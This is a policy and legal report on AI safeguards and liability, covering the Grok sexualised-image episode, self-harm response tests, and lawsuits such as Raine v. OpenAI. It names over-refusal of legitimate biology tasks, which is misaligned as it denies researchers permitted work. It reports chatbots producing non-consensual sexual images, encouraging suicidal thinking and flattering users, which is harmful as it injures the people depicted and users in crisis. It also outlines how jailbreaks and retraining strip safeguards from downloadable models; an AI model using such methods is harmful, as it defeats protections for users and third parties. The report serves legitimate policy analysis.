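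People devise more inventive attacks than machines do. When Anthropic invited the public to defeat an earlier version in February 2025, 339 people took part and four got through all eight levels. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests several companies' models, found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that safeguards were getting harder to defeat. The time the institute's experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Needing seven hours will deter many people, though not a determined expert.

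An average refusal rate can hide who gets refused. *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a paper by biotech researchers, found that AI systems refused between 7 and 74 per cent of legitimate biology tasks. That range and the figure of one request in 2,000 come from different systems, but both could be true of the same filter, because few people ask a chatbot about toxins. If one request in 1,000 came from legitimate work on toxins, a filter could block half of those requests and still refuse only one request in 2,000 overall. The company and most of its customers would hardly notice the filter, while nearly all the refusals would fall on one profession. Developers should therefore report refusals separately for the fields their filters are most likely to affect.

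### How newer models respond to people in distress

A person in distress usually isn't trying to get past a safeguard. The main protection is training the model to detect signs of danger, avoid encouraging self-harm and direct the person to help. Anthropic also runs a classifier that checks conversations on its own app for signs of risk and displays helpline details.

OpenAI reported its results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), and Anthropic reported its own in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, ran an outside test for *The Illusion of AI Safety* (October 2025). The table shows the share of responses each grader considered acceptable.

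| Test | Older model | Newer model | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm | Earlier GPT-5: 77% | GPT-5, October 2025: 91% | OpenAI, automatically |
| Single messages suggesting risk | Claude Opus 4.1: 97.2% | Claude Opus 4.5: 98.6% | Anthropic |
| Longer test conversations | Claude Opus 4.1: 56% | Claude Opus 4.5: 86% | Anthropic |
| Real conversations that an older model had begun | Claude Opus 4.1: 36% | Claude Opus 4.5: 70% | Anthropic |
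| 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs | GPT-4o: 57% | GPT-5, before October update: 48% | The Center |

OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge its models' answers. On suicide and self-harm, they found 52 per cent fewer unsatisfactory answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even experts do not share one standard.

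The Center's result points the other way, though the gap between the two models it tested is small enough to be chance. OpenAI objected that the Center tested the model before the October update and through the interface for programmers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. The result is therefore a poor guide to ChatGPT. But other companies build their products on the same interface, so the result is still relevant to what a deployer receives if it doesn't add its own safeguards.

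Anthropic's figures suggest that single messages are now easy for its model to handle. The model does worse when it takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong, and conversations with a person in crisis may go wrong over weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

All these tests assess only what the model wrote and do not track what happened to the person afterwards. As with safety training at work, better behaviour does not necessarily reduce harm. Better answers to someone in crisis are worth having anyway, but nobody has yet measured how many deaths or injuries they prevent.

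### Grok in January 2026

The Grok episode comes closest to a before-and-after test of a safeguard on a product with millions of users. xAI's social network, X, first warned users and later changed the product.

On X, users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok's public account to alter it, and the result appeared in public. xAI introduced a mode for adult content in August 2025, and in December a growing number of users asked Grok to sexualise photographs of real people, some of them minors. Requests surged after Musk shared images from the tool on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

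Conger and her co-authors used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted images of men and children. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated a total of just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

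X first responded officially on 3 January, warning through its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". The company said it removed such material, suspended accounts and worked with the police. It announced no change to Grok, as Ars Technica reported in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Three days later, Grok was still carrying out requests to sexualise photographs of women, according to Chan (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*.

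On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app stayed free. On 15 January, twelve days after the warning, X announced "technological measures" to stop the account from sexualising photographs of real people. According to TechSpot (2026), these also applied to subscribers, although some users reported that they were easy to bypass.

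For *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the European research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok's account made between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for any kind of content. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53 per cent of them. By 13–14 January, the share had fallen below 10 per cent.

The improvement was mostly confined to the public account. Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to sexualise them, often adding that the person had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. The drop from 82 to 67 per cent could be chance. When the reporters gave identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined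 every one.

AI Forensics also found that Grok's own website and app were still producing far more explicit material than the account on X, and that on 20 January people could still use Grok to make sexualised images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described a further test, which Grok still failed and in which Gemini's results were mixed.

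### What else changed that month

The fall on X cannot all be credited to the safeguards it announced on 15 January, because the share had already dropped a day or two earlier. By then X had also restricted who could use the feature. Verified users, who usually pay for their status, made 22 per cent of the images before the restriction and nearly all of them afterwards.

X had probably altered Grok before it announced the change, and AI Forensics also took the fall in the share as a sign of new safeguards. A change of users alone could explain the whole fall only if fewer than 10 per cent of verified users' images had been of this kind beforehand, compared with about 65 per cent of everyone else's, which is possible but unlikely.

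Governments were also threatening action, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and X suspended some users. The trend began with Musk's posts and might have faded anyway. Some users may have moved to the Grok app, which the counts on X would not have covered. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and that X blocked his organisation's research into it. A fall in Grok's output therefore need not mean an equal fall in such images across X.

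The evidence about the warning is even weaker. Grok's account posted 4.4 million images over nine days, and five of those days came after the warning. The warning did not stop the posting, but a total for all nine days cannot show whether the posting slowed. The warning also threatened only people who made illegal content, and the law on sexualised images of adults differs between countries.

DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that X's rules had already banned sexual images of people without their consent. They contrast X's response with Google's after Gemini produced historically absurd pictures of Nazis. Google switched off the feature until it had a fix, whereas X began charging for Grok's. On 14 January Musk blamed "adversarial hacking", but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests had been enough, so this was foreseeable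 misuse of a feature that was working as built.

Grok is therefore the best example so far for critics who say that AI companies blame users instead of improving the design. The hazard was public, rivals' products showed that a workable safeguard existed, and the company warned users before it changed the product. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. This suggests neglect, but it does not show that managers treated the warning as a reason to leave Grok unchanged. The twelve-day delay was also short compared with the decades that British railways went without automatic couplings.

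### What regulators have done

Eleven months later, neither of the two main investigations in Europe has reached a decision. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed the new measures but continued the investigation. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, and that it then planned to audit how Grok behaved on X in February and March.

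In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) makes no finding yet on whether X broke the law. If X did, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission announced its own investigation of X on 26 January, under a law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. California's attorney general had opened an investigation on 14 January.

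The EU has also amended its AI Act to ban, since 2 December, AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or any child sexual abuse material. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains how the ban divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban by designing a system to make such material, or by failing to take reasonable technical measures to prevent it when the system's design makes it reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose.

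A provider therefore cannot satisfy this law with a line in its user agreement. Penalties reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites for making such images were still available in the EU on the day the ban began. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but companies had known the date since July, and the only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law.

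### Models that anyone can download

X could change Grok for everyone at once because the model runs on the company's servers. A developer that publishes a model for download gives up that power. People who download it do not have to run the developer's filters or age checks, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reported removing the refusal training from one of Meta's models for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities. The developer can publish a safer version later, but it cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

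Filtering the training data lasts longer than adding safeguards after training, because the model never acquires the dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material useful for biological weapons from the training text and trained models from scratch on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing subject with up to 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

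The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and could still use dangerous information supplied in a request or found by a search tool. The method also works only for some hazards. A developer can remove specialised papers on pathogens from the training data, but not the ordinary English that a model needs to write a phishing email.

Because others can undo most safeguards on a downloadable model, the developer's main decision is whether to release it at all. Before releasing its gpt-oss models for download in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer hacking. It released the models after finding that this version was less capable than o3, which people could use only through OpenAI's service. By running this test, OpenAI treated the removal of safeguards as foreseeable misuse, but the result holds only for the training methods and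 tools available at the time.

Deployers have to handle the risks that built-in safeguards don't cover. A school that runs a downloaded model for its pupils must choose the filters, check ages, watch for abuse and install newer versions. The school may have no staff who can test a filter, so a developer that publishes a model could at least include working filters and switch them on by default.

Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that EU law now makes anyone who deliberately alters an open model, such as by removing its safeguards, responsible for the result as a new system. This addresses a concern of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which had warned that making the original developers liable for every misuse by others would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies. But regulators can enforce the rule more easily against a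 business that sells the altered model than against someone who uses it in private.

### Where safeguards and rules need each other

Safeguards have the clearest advantage over rules when a system can recognise a harmful request and the user will not try very hard to get around them. They also matter most when the person at risk is not the user. Only a change to the product, or restraint by strangers, could have protected the women and children in the Grok images.

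A safeguard cannot detect every reason a request is wrong, such as the lack of consent from the person in a photograph. A developer that does not want to refuse every sexual image of a real person can ask users to confirm consent, but the protection then depends on a rule requiring consent and on the punishment for lying.

Filters depend on rules because somebody has to decide what to block. Anthropic's researchers trained theirs on a written list of forbidden content. If such a list is vague, or covers weapons but omits dangerous medical advice, the filter will have the same gaps. Rules also depend on filters, because a company that cannot detect misuse has little chance of banning the people responsible.

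Filters and account monitoring work best against a persistent attacker. A filter that takes seven hours to defeat may block hundreds of requests in that time, and a company that reviews them can close the account before the attacker succeeds. This works only while the model stays on the company's servers. Someone attacking a downloaded copy can keep trying without the developer knowing.

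## Whether courts let developers pass the cost of harm to users

A user agreement may make the user bear the loss when safeguards fail, but American courts have long refused to let manufacturers escape injury claims just by printing a warning or a waiver. OpenAI has raised misuse and its terms of use as defenses in a case about a teenager's death. No court appears to have decided whether either defense can defeat such a claim.

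### What the law requires of a manufacturer

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made much of it. California's law matters most here because the largest group of chatbot cases is there. An injured person can sue for negligence, which requires proving that the company was careless. They can also sue in *strict liability*, which requires proving only that the product was defective and caused the injury.

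In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court gave claimants two ways to prove that a product's design is defective. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a way the maker could foresee. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, and what a safer alternative would have cost. For a chatbot, they might have to weigh the harm a filter would have prevented against the legitimate requests it would have blocked.

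A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. A good warning can defeat that claim but not necessarily a claim about the design. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that judges often consult, treats warnings as no substitute for a reasonably safe design, so a manufacturer that could cheaply have covered a set screw cannot defend leaving it exposed by pointing to a sign. The institute's 1965 version let sellers assume that people would read and obey an adequate warning, and some courts still rely on that version. Research on how people treat online terms and notices gives that assumption little support.

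Misuse is a complete defence only in unusual cases. California's standard jury instructions require the manufacturer to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it was the sole cause of the harm. Standing on a chair, for example, would not qualify, because a chair maker should expect people to do it.

Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what the company pays. Under *comparative fault*, a jury divides responsibility by percentage. If the loss is $10 million and the jury puts 30 per cent of the fault on the injured user, the company pays at most $7 million. In Pittsburgh in 1906, the same finding would have left the user with nothing. The Miami jury in the Tesla case divided fault this way, and Tesla was still liable even though the driver bore the larger share.

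Contract clauses protect developers least against claims for physical injury. Under the 1998 *Restatement*, a disclaimer or waiver would not block such a claim if a new product caused the injury. California's Civil Code also voids clauses that excuse a company's own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. Courts are therefore more likely to enforce a clause such as Anthropic's $100 limit against a customer who lost money than against one who was hurt. Someone who never accepted the agreement is not normally bound by it.

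These protections are strongest for products, so it matters whether a chatbot is a product or a service. California courts refuse to enforce waivers for some essential services, such as hospital care, but often enforce them for gyms and sports. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

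### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They said he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and come to confide in it about his distress.

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The parents say ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and drew him away from his family. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the further claim that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but let talk of self-harm continue. If true, this helps the family under the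 risk-benefit test because it suggests OpenAI already had a way to stop a conversation.

The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* added an allegation in October 2025 that OpenAI had twice relaxed its instructions to the model about self-harm, so that it would continue such conversations instead of refusing them. If the family can prove this, the conduct would be more serious than neglecting a hazard, because the company would have weakened a safeguard it already had.

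OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted in the weeks before his death.

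The answer, as quoted by Futurism, then attributed the harm, "in whole or in part", to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also cited its terms, which prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. In a section limiting liability, OpenAI told users not to rely on output as their only source of truth.

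Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including Adam for using ChatGPT the way its designers built it to work. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and that the court needed the full picture, including difficult facts about Adam's life. The company filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them secret.

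Both sides can use the 100 referrals. They show that ChatGPT's training often worked as OpenAI intended, which weakens any claim that the company did nothing. They also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. A referral helps only if a distressed teenager acts on it, so jurors would have to consider whether a stronger safeguard was available and what else ChatGPT wrote.

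### What pleading misuse does and doesn't show

Lawyers include many defences in a defendant's answer to a lawsuit because the defendant can lose any that are left out. OpenAI's reference to misuse is therefore an argument it may ask a court to accept, and no judge had accepted it when the company published its statement.

The five kinds of use in OpenAI's sentence would also have different legal effects. Only "unforeseeable use" comes close to the complete defence. "Improper use" could support a finding of comparative fault, and "unauthorized use" refers to the contract. The clause about relying on output as a source of truth fits the case poorly, because the family's main complaint is about encouragement and isolation, not a factual error.

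OpenAI would struggle to prove that nobody could foresee a suicidal teenager confiding in ChatGPT. A rule against a use is evidence that the company had thought of it, and OpenAI had trained the model to respond to such conversations. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate came six months after Adam's death, so it cannot establish what OpenAI knew in April, but it makes such conversations hard to call extraordinary.

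Comparative fault is a more realistic legal argument, though a jury may be reluctant to fault a 16-year-old in crisis. His age also weakens the argument based on the terms, because California generally lets minors withdraw from contracts.

### The coordinated cases

On 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated twelve California cases against OpenAI, including the Raine case, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The Raines opposed coordination. The order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over, and in the meantime barred motions challenging the complaints.

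The lawyers who asked for coordination argue that a common set of design choices made users psychologically dependent: memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, prompts that kept conversations going, and constant availability. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

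By July there were about two dozen cases. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. Four more suits followed in October, and the group behind them expects the suits to join the proceeding. None of the reported orders decides whether ChatGPT was defective, whether misuse excuses OpenAI, or whether the company's terms limit what it owes.

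Two of the claims come from the estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams. Soelberg killed Adams and then himself in August 2025, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. Adams was not the one talking to ChatGPT, so a user agreement between OpenAI and her son would be a weak defense against her estate's claim.

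On 13 April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause the son's case while the state case went ahead. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that OpenAI had argued the federal case must give way to the state one. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Seeborg's reasoning that the company might have known of a risk to other people but not of the same risk to the user, or the reverse. A failure-to-warn claim could therefore succeed for one death and fail for the other. The ruling decided only which court should hear the dispute.

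A woman said that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI suspended his account on 8 April, she sued the next day, and a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account closed and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her lawyer said that OpenAI had refused to act for months. The order gave OpenAI a temporary duty to prevent harm but did not decide who was to blame or who should pay.

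### The Florida State University shooting

The victims of a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 were also third parties. The widow of a man killed there is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no means of knowing the gunman's plans, and that the law did not require it to give any warning that might have stopped him. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments* (2026), in its account of Florida's separate investigation, reports that OpenAI had earlier said ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity.

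This defence is stronger than the misuse defence in Raine. The gunman intended the harm, and innocent people ask about weapons, busy times and public buildings every day. But a company that hosts a model can review a whole account, so much may depend on what the gunman's conversations contained when read together. Florida's prosecutors have asked OpenAI for its policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes to the police. Those records could show what the company expected its monitoring to catch.

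### A case in which the warnings helped

The main American ruling to count warnings in a developer's favour concerns a false statement, not an injury. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

OpenAI first argued that the journalist had deliberately misused the tool and broken its terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. The court refused to dismiss the case on that basis but gave no reasons, so its refusal gives little indication of whether misuse is a valid defence.

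OpenAI won in May 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the judge, Tracie Cason, relied partly on warnings. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI's terms said that output could be wrong. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes this as one of three independent grounds for the ruling. The other two were that Walters had not shown the necessary fault by OpenAI and that he could not recover damages.

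A warning matters more in defamation than in product liability because a defamation claim depends on what the reader would believe. A warning may lead a journalist to doubt an accusation, but it doesn't make a dangerous design safer. Still, Walters lost partly because of warnings addressed to someone else, and he had no chance to check the answer before Riehl saw it.

Law professor Eric Goldman considers the case too weak to teach much, but he points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if such disclaimers are enough, defamation claims over chatbot errors have little chance of succeeding. A commentary by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) defends the result because it encourages companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. That defence depends on courts continuing to require companies to reduce errors, since a company that could rely on a disclaimer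 alone would have less reason to pay for accuracy. The German court that refused to let Google rely on its advice to double-check answers took a stricter view.

### Causation, speech and Section 230

OpenAI's best argument in many of the injury cases may be causation. A plaintiff has to prove that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm, and someone who dies by suicide may have been ill for years before using it. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ends other people's liability, with exceptions such as when the defendant caused the mental state that led to it. The plaintiffs reply that a company whose product worsens a vulnerable person's condition should be liable for the additional harm. Chat logs of what the system wrote cannot establish what would have happened without it.

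Developers also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, a federal judge in Florida let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, says the law does not protect all speech. The widow in the Florida State University case makes a similar argument, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

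The same judge allowed the product claims in Garcia to continue because they concerned design features of the app. That reasoning helps a family that objects to flattery or missing age checks more than it helps a patient who received the wrong dose. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected product claims by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, holding that the ideas and information in a book are not a product. The court treated aeronautical charts differently because it thought they were more like a compass than a book about compasses. A patient suing over a dose would want to show that a medical chatbot is more like a chart than a book.

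Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives websites broad protection from claims over material that other people post. According to press reports, OpenAI also invoked it in its answer to the Raine complaint. The law covers information "provided by another", and ChatGPT composes its own responses, which makes that defense harder. OpenAI can argue that the model works from users' prompts and text that other people wrote. The plaintiffs avoid some of this dispute by suing over ChatGPT's design instead of particular sentences, as plaintiffs have done with social media.

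Finally, a developer may say that nobody can identify the part of a model that produced a bad answer or, therefore, specify a safer design. The National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how little developers understand about why a model chooses particular words. That gap in understanding makes it hard to claim that OpenAI should have trained the model differently. It is much less of an obstacle to a claim that OpenAI should have added an age check, a filter or a rule for ending conversations, because engineers can add these without explaining how the model works internally.

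### When a safety promise becomes evidence

Users usually cannot enforce a company's safety pledge, but a government can sue if the pledge misled the public. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products.

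The states use OpenAI's promises as evidence. In July 2023 the company said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. The states call that pledge unfulfilled and part of a façade of safety. They also cite the company's non-profit status, which they say it has largely abandoned, and the age ratings of 12 and 13 it claimed for its app. Iowa adds a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, after the intrusion at Hugging Face.

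In Raine, OpenAI can argue about what Adam did, but a state deception suit depends mainly on what a company told the public and whether it was misleading. One customer's breach of the terms is mostly irrelevant there, and the state never agreed to those terms.

The states still have to prove their case. A company that sincerely makes a promise and later changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. A pledge of a specific share of computing power is easier to check than a claim to be "trustworthy", which a court might dismiss as ordinary advertising. But few parents choosing an app would have known about the computing pledge, so the age rating may be better evidence that the company misled them. Any penalties would normally go to the state, although a court could also order changes to the product.

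The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint*, filed in June, relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October. According to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, Texas alleges that ChatGPT gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

Private plaintiffs are trying another way to turn promises into legal duties. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for "negligent undertaking" alongside the usual design claims. Under this doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, if that increases the danger or leads people to rely on the protection. A hotel that advertises a lifeguard but doesn't provide one may therefore be more exposed to liability than a hotel that tells guests to swim at their own risk.

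Both approaches could make companies promise less. A lawyer might advise a developer to replace a measurable commitment with a vague one, or to say nothing. California's SB 53 makes this harder by requiring safety frameworks, but only for catastrophic risks.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national law against deceptive and unfair business practices, is also investigating. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and limited the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena requires a company to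 provide evidence but is not a finding that the company broke the law.

### New rules in Europe and America

The European Union has gone further than American courts in settling these questions, and has done so through legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI used over the internet, and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. An injured person does not have to prove negligence.

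Under Article 15, a company cannot use a contract to limit or exclude this liability to the injured person. According to the directive's introductory text, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable misuse includes mistakes by people who are not concentrating and the behaviour of children. A court may still reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault.

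Claimants often struggle to prove how complex software failed, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive may not cover every bad answer. Its introductory text says that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. European courts will have to decide between a developer who could argue that a wrong dose is information and a patient who could argue that the defect lies in the software that produced it. The directive also leaves purely financial losses and damaged reputations to other laws.

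The EU's 1993 law on unfair terms covers more kinds of contract. A standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides. The law's list of terms that may be unfair begins with those that exclude or limit a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury. Even if a court strikes out such a term, the consumer still needs a valid claim.

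California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a firm's agent deletes a customer's files, for example, the firm cannot defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. The law leaves other defences available, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a developer can still argue that the user was at fault.

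The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. It would classify AI systems as products, allow claims for defective design, failure to warn and broken express warranties, and restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

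### What courts have decided

| Case | Decided | Not decided |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia, 2025 | Claims about a chatbot's design features can proceed as product claims | Whether the app was defective or caused the death; whether its output is protected speech |
| Walters, 2025 | Warnings helped defeat a defamation claim | Whether warnings can defeat an injury claim |
| Coordinated California cases, including Raine, 2026 | The cases will proceed together | Misuse, the terms of use, defect and causation |
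| Federal case over Soelberg's death, 2026 | It need not wait for the state case | OpenAI's liability |

The Florida State University arguments, the states' deception claims, and the family's allegation that OpenAI deliberately relaxed its safeguards are only the parties' claims.

Many of these questions may never reach a jury. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Garcia case and several others, so there was no verdict on the design. But according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), plaintiffs whose claims survive an early motion gain access to design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. A developer can therefore face substantial costs even if it wins. Those records could show whether managers knew of a workable safeguard and chose to rely on a warning or a rule instead.
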